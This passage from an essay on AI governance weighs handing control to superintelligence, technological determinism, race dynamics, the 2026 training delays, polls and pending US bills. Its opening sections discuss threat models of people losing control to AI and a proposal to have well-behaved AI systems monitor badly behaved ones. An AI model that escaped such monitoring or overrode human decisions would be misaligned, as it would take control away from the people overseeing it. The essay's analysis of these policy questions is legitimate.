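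One of his proposals is to give political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they made nearly all decisions. That could happen quite soon. The world's Nvidia chips could run about 320 million virtual researchers by the middle of 2030, on Trammell and Korinek's figures, if suitable software existed and the chips' capacity kept growing at the same rate. That is more than the number of Americans who can vote. Whoever paid for the chips would decide how many digital voters there were and what they were like.

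Bentham's Bulldog answers that good decisions may matter more than who makes them, especially if those decisions affect far more minds than there are people. Readers who value self-government for its own sake won't accept this. Even those who care only about results need a way to tell whether an AI is wiser than they are or just more persuasive.

The claim that handing control to AI is the least bad outcome is harder to dismiss. It assumes that someone will build superintelligence, and that people who insist on making every decision will then lose to people who let machines decide. For example, an army that waits for a general to approve each move may lose to one that doesn't, and a general who approves plans she can't understand isn't really in control. Given those assumptions, a well-meaning AI government could be better than extinction or a dictator with an obedient AI.

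Mowshowitz accepts much of this reasoning but not its starting point. He writes that every alternative he knows of is either worse than a handover or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. He thinks most AI companies have nothing better to offer than a handover, which they know people don't want, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps the AI, will work something out.

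The best alternative Mowshowitz discusses comes from Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI. Barak would use well-behaved AI systems to monitor others, and keep the well-behaved ones far enough ahead that badly behaved ones never become strong enough to endanger the world. But Barak thinks people would quickly lose control on the current path. According to Mowshowitz, the plan would also require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

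Mowshowitz's argument depends on nobody finding a better plan, and he says he would welcome one. It is still a serious problem for companies that promise both superintelligence and human control. Since they propose to build superintelligence, they need to explain how people would overrule a system that understood the decision much better than they did, and why a competitor that didn't let people overrule its system wouldn't overtake them.

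However, people could lose self-government even if no one built superintelligence. A machine doesn't have to outthink the best people at everything to replace most clerks, police officers and soldiers. A country that automated all of their jobs with ordinary AGI could end up with a government that didn't need its citizens.

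## Is full automation inevitable, or can the goal be changed?

The founders of Mechanize think machines will take over all paid work whatever anyone decides, which would leave little point in arguing about whether companies should aim for it. The history they cite makes it likely that somebody will build AGI once it is feasible, unless governments agree to prevent it. That history is much weaker evidence about how people will use AGI, or how soon. AI companies find it hard to slow down alone, and their attempts in 2026 gained very little time. Governments have more options, though most of the AI bills before Congress would change how fast AI develops rather than what companies build it to do.

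### The argument for inevitability

Technological determinism is the view that physics and economics, not human choice, fix which technologies get built. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend a strong version of it. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will still reach the valley floor. Their argument has five steps:

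1. Inventions appear soon after they become possible, often from several people at once, so no single inventor's decision matters much.
2. Societies that have never met develop similar technologies, so culture doesn't matter much either.
3. Governments can hold back a technology that has a good substitute or pays off slowly, but not one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.
4. AI that fully replaces workers has such an advantage over AI that assists them.
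5. Full automation will therefore happen, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it.

### Does every invention arrive on time?

Barnett and colleagues give good examples of simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that independent multiple discovery was "in principle the dominant pattern" in science. AI seems to fit this pattern. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If OpenAI had never existed, another company would probably have built something similar within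 a few years.

But a list of simultaneous inventions leaves out the inventions that were feasible for decades before anyone tried them. Using CRISPR to edit genes, Amodei's favourite example of what AI could speed up, is one of them.

The comparison between isolated societies has a similar weakness. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, currency and tax officials, although their ancestors had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues also mention the wheel, but it supports their argument less well. People in ancient Mexico made small wheeled figures but no carts, probably because they had no large animals to pull them. The Inca governed perhaps ten million people with records kept on knotted cords instead of in writing.

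Determinists can reasonably attribute these differences to local circumstances. But wages, laws and trade unions are local circumstances too, and they could affect whether people use AI to replace workers, just as the lack of oxen affected whether Mexicans used the wheel.

### Cloning, nuclear power and the bomb

Some countries have given up nuclear power, and nobody has cloned a person, as far as we know. Barnett and colleagues respond that countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal, gas and hydroelectricity. Cloning, they argue, would take decades or even centuries to give a country much of an advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation.

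The essay's answer about nuclear power weakens its argument considerably. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. Both countries had the same science available, but they made different choices. This contradicts the essay's claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now", though not its narrower claim about technologies that have no substitute. Whether the narrower claim covers AGI depends on whether specialised models and assistants for workers are good enough substitutes for it. In medicine, they come at least fairly close to being good enough.

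The answer about cloning is better. A cloned child would have no economic or military use for about twenty years, so the world's restraint on cloning is weak evidence of how it would treat a technology that is useful within months. Cloning is an exception their rule allows, but a rule is hard to test if every technology people have refused counts as an exception.

Nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues use as their own example, are a fairer test because nothing else gives a country comparable military power. Nobody prevented the first bomb, but its spread has been limited. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today only nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections and allies' promises of protection have kept this powerful weapon out of most countries' hands for eighty years, which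 is more control than the essay suggests is possible.

Inspectors can look for nuclear programmes because enriching uranium takes large, unusual factories. Encryption software was much harder to control. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, but Barnett and colleagues point out that the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Training a leading AI model is like enriching uranium in that it takes enormous data centres full of chips that few companies can make, but the finished model is a file that anyone can copy, like encryption software. Limits on AI are therefore more likely to work if they apply before training, though they will get harder to enforce as developers learn to train equally good models with less computing power.

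Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can delay a technology, but they underrate how much this matters. A twenty-year delay could give people time to establish a secure claim on the income from machines before their wages collapse. Even if full automation is inevitable, that is not a reason to hurry it.

### Would replacement always win?

To argue that full automation should beat assistance, Barnett and colleagues compare two ways to clean a room. One gives a human cleaner a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm. The other uses a humanoid robot that does the whole job. The cleaner has to be in the room however good her tools are, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

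Robots and people can both clean a thousand rooms, so the choice between them depends on cost. Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and cleans two rooms an hour, which is $10 a room. If better tools let her clean four, the cost falls to $5 a room plus the cost of the tools. A robot is cheaper only if its purchase, repairs and supervision come to less than that per room. For cleaning, they probably will eventually, because machines, unlike labour, tend to get cheaper.

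But hardly anyone minds who cleans a hotel room, whereas many people would object to a machine sentencing them to prison, even if it cost less than a judge. The example also assumes that customers can easily switch to whoever automates first. Rotterdam opened an automated container terminal in 1993, while the dockworkers' contract on the American East and Gulf coasts still forbids fully automated terminals. The American ports have stayed in business because it makes no sense to unload cargo for New York in Rotterdam. American shoppers presumably pay a little more because of the ban.

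Software companies and law firms have much less protection, since their customers can quickly switch to a competitor. The competitive argument is strong for work that people can buy from anywhere, and weaker for courts, hospitals, schools and ports. It is strongest for armies, because their rivals are the least likely to accept a rule.

### One discovery, several designs

Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the discovery didn't determine how power reactors would be designed. American companies built reactors cooled by ordinary water, partly because the Navy had developed that design for submarines. Britain chose gas, and Canada chose heavy water. The evidence about inventors and isolated societies concerns which technologies appear, so it doesn't show that their designs are inevitable.

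AI developers have similar choices. *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* (2026) treats the chatbot as one design among several and discusses systems that people would use without holding a conversation. Unger and Narayanan reject the assumption that AI has "a deep internal logic that favors automation" and blame the bias towards automation partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science.

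In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson use renewable energy as their main example of a technology that governments and campaigners redirected. Engineers made working silicon solar cells in the 1950s, but the electricity was far too expensive for ordinary use. Governments then paid for research and guaranteed good prices for solar power, as Germany did from 2000. Manufacturers, above all in China, learned to make panels more cheaply as they produced more of them, and the price fell by about 90% in the 2010s. Cheap solar power was always physically possible, but it arrived when it did because people had decided to pay for its development.

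This is good evidence that public policy can create an alternative, though it took decades. It is weaker evidence that policy can stop the original technology, since the world still burns enormous amounts of coal. Electricity is also the same product whatever its source, so governments could easily tell what they were paying for. A subsidy for AI that assists workers would have to distinguish it from AI that replaces them, but the same program often does both.

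### Why nobody wants to slow down first

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of the leading AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's progress. Its signatories, who now number 1,386, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. The table gives an example with two companies and invented payoffs. Company A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

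| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing to take the market. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed down.

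A law can change the result. Suppose the government takes 2 points from any company that races. Racing is then worth 2 if the other company slows down and −1 if it doesn't, so slowing down is better either way. A company that wouldn't slow down alone can therefore sincerely ask for a law that requires companies to slow down.

The payoffs also depend on what the companies believe about AGI. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the race rests on an unstated assumption that whoever builds AGI will be able to control it. If the companies doubted this, winning might be worth 2 instead of 4. Each would then slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, so the remaining problem would be trust. Placing outside evaluators inside each company could help build it.

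The United States and China are in a similar position, but no government can fine them both. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears authoritarian rivals. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown that applied only to American companies could therefore erase that lead quickly.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks making superintelligence safe will require many years of slower progress. Since America isn't many years ahead, the group thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. It wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China it is serious. If China still insisted on racing, the group would have America resume as slowly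 as it could without losing.

A pause would hurt the United States if China used the time to overtake it. But neither country gains from winning a race to build a system it can't control, which is the best reason to think a deal is possible. The two governments have taken a small step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, as Amodei notes. A treaty would need much more, because each side would have to check what the other was doing in its data centres.

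### What the 2026 slowdowns achieved

Anthropic has tried slowing down on its own. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

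The delay is substantial for Anthropic's competitive position but does very little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so much of the progress that would have gone into its AI model still happens.

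Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. Their results are beside Lifland's in the table.

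| Length of wait | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI able to do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The total delay is longer than a single wait because each new model helps build the next. It isn't very long, though, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates assume that the rule applies the whole time AI is accelerating its own development. They also come from one model of a process nobody has observed, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If only American companies had to wait, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up at least 30% of their lead over China, and perhaps most of it.

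Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks all this is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 is closer, and he himself wants to stop the car. The comparison is fair if AI development really is close to catastrophe. However, Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety and alignment.

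### Can competitors agree to slow down?

The companies could escape the race by agreeing to slow down together, but American competition law may forbid this. On 18 September four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of other subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September, the same day he published it. They also cite the July statement by employees.

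The subscribers object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for rules.

Public agreement with an essay isn't necessarily a contract, so the subscribers may struggle to prove there was a deal. If there was one, a concern for safety may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding competitively. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

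Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Whatever the merits of the subscribers' case, I think they're right that a few companies shouldn't decide the pace of AI in a private agreement, because the same agreement could protect the companies' profits. But without a waiver or a law, each company has to slow down alone, which the payoffs above discourage.

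### Do institutions already set the pace?

Companies' decisions about training matter less if the rest of society limits how quickly AI can change anything. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They find technological determinism both among AI company chiefs who expect a century of progress in a few years and among some of the industry's strongest critics. These critics concentrate on slowing the technology because they too assume that it will overwhelm institutions.

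Electricity is a good precedent. Thomas Edison opened his first large power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors didn't drive half the machinery in American factories until about 1920. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the new motors. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet.

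On this view, people outside AI companies have real influence over what AI does. A hospital can decide that a doctor must approve each treatment, and a court can refuse evidence that nobody can explain. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to do more than resist. They criticise opposition to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and they want regulators to ask how drug trials could be faster instead of treating their length as fixed.

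Institutions are least able to slow AI research itself, because it happens inside a few companies that can change their own procedures quickly. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but doubt that it is close. In their tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the original research papers that AI agents tried to produce. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks that a computer can mark and open-ended ones. Their doubt is reasonable, but METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled suggests that AI can speed research up a great deal before it can do research alone.

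### Who has a claim to decide?

AI companies own their computers and know more than anyone else about their models. That gives them a good claim to decide how to build a product, but not to decide what risks everybody else should bear. A drug company needs permission before it tests a drug on people, and the owner of a nuclear power station needs a licence, however expert its engineers are. People whose jobs or lives depend on AI also have a claim to be heard, including patients who would benefit from faster progress and people abroad who can't vote in American elections.

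Americans seem to want more control over AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About 80% thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only about half thought it that important to promote innovation, and slightly fewer to compete with China, which is the reason politicians most often give for developing AI quickly.

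Other polls had similar results. Half the voters in a September survey thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). In October, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

These results depend partly on the questions. People who think AI is developing too fast may still want it to take over most jobs eventually. Respondents can also tell a pollster that protecting workers and promoting growth are both very important, whereas a government may have to choose between them.

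In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". Well over 100,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the conservative strategist Steve Bannon. In the institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. That figure doesn't separate people who want a delay from those who want a permanent ban. Only 5% supported the status quo, but the institute described it as fast and unregulated, and few people would choose a policy described that way.

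The statement's demand for public consent is good, but it applies only to superintelligence. A company could meet it fully and still build machines that do most people's jobs as well as people do.

In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Common Cause, Consumer Reports and others in asking senators to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). Companies still have a lot of influence over what those standards would be. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers could have made it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

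### Taxes, public money and limits on autonomy

Governments can already affect the direction of AI through taxes. If Congress taxed labour and capital equally, firms would no longer have a tax reason to automate jobs, though this would change the direction of AI only to a limited extent. At today's rates, a firm saves money by replacing a person who costs $100 before tax with any machine that costs less than about $124. Equal taxes would lower that threshold to $100. Replacing the person with a $110 machine would then no longer save money, but replacing them with a $10 machine still would. Equal taxes would therefore help most while AI is still expensive or unreliable, and would help less each year as AI improved.

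Governments can change the direction of technology by funding tools that companies neglect, as the United States did with interactive computing. In 1962 Licklider, who had proposed a partnership between people and computers, took charge of a new computing office at the Pentagon's research agency. The office funded Engelbart's laboratory and much of the early work in the field. Governments today would find it harder to match private spending. Anthropic's computing commitments, at the lower estimate of $637 billion, are about seventy times the yearly budget of America's National Science Foundation. Public money would achieve more if spent on things that companies won't share, such as open records of how lawyers and doctors do their work, though these records could help train AI to replace those workers as well as assist them.

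Governments can also influence technology by buying it. In the early 1960s the US Air Force and NASA bought most of the world's integrated circuits, which gave manufacturers a reason to improve them and cut their prices. A public health service could similarly insist on software that shows doctors its reasoning and lets them overrule it. Such requirements would change the direction of AI in medicine and education, where the state is a large customer, but have little effect on advertising or accountancy. However, a government short of money may prefer to replace its own staff, and armies have strong reasons to want autonomous weapons.

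The most direct way to change the goal is to limit systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre proposes holding developers strictly liable for harm from such systems, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Insurance for a narrow tool would then cost much less than for a general agent. The rule would need to cover how people use models as well as how companies train them, since a programmer can write a short program that turns a model that only answers questions into a simple agent.

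Unger and Narayanan prefer a bottom-up approach that works through the market and needs no new law. They think a small but growing number of businesses have become interested in it after disappointing attempts at automation. The approach would stop working if full automation offered businesses better value.

### What Congress was considering in December 2026

Members of Congress have proposed several bills on advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a more radical bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

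| Bill | Main provisions | Direction or speed? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Speed, when the regulator blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Speed of release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability for models' unintended actions, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Mainly speed, with some effect on direction |
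| Sanders–Casar bill | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on the most advanced AI until new rules are in place | Both |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, could affect the direction of AI development in two ways. The regulator could require companies to keep a certain level of human oversight, which in practice would let it ban fully automated AI research. Liability for unintended actions would also make autonomous agents riskier to sell than tools that wait for instructions. The Act is the only one of the three Commerce Department bills with a Republican backer. Its greatest weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but the limits on growth might come too late if AI keeps accelerating.

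The Sanders–Casar bill has the least chance of passing. It would ban any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". That phrase is as vague as most definitions of AGI, so a court would have to decide which abilities count. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which makes the vagueness more serious. The bill also defines superintelligence as a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what its supporters fear.

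Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, so some of these ideas may do better than they would have in 2026, though President Trump could still veto them. All four bills, as Hashim and colleagues and Cappelletti describe them, deal mainly with whether AI is safe. A company could comply with all of them and still replace every clerk in the country with a reliable, well-supervised system, if that system wasn't superintelligent.
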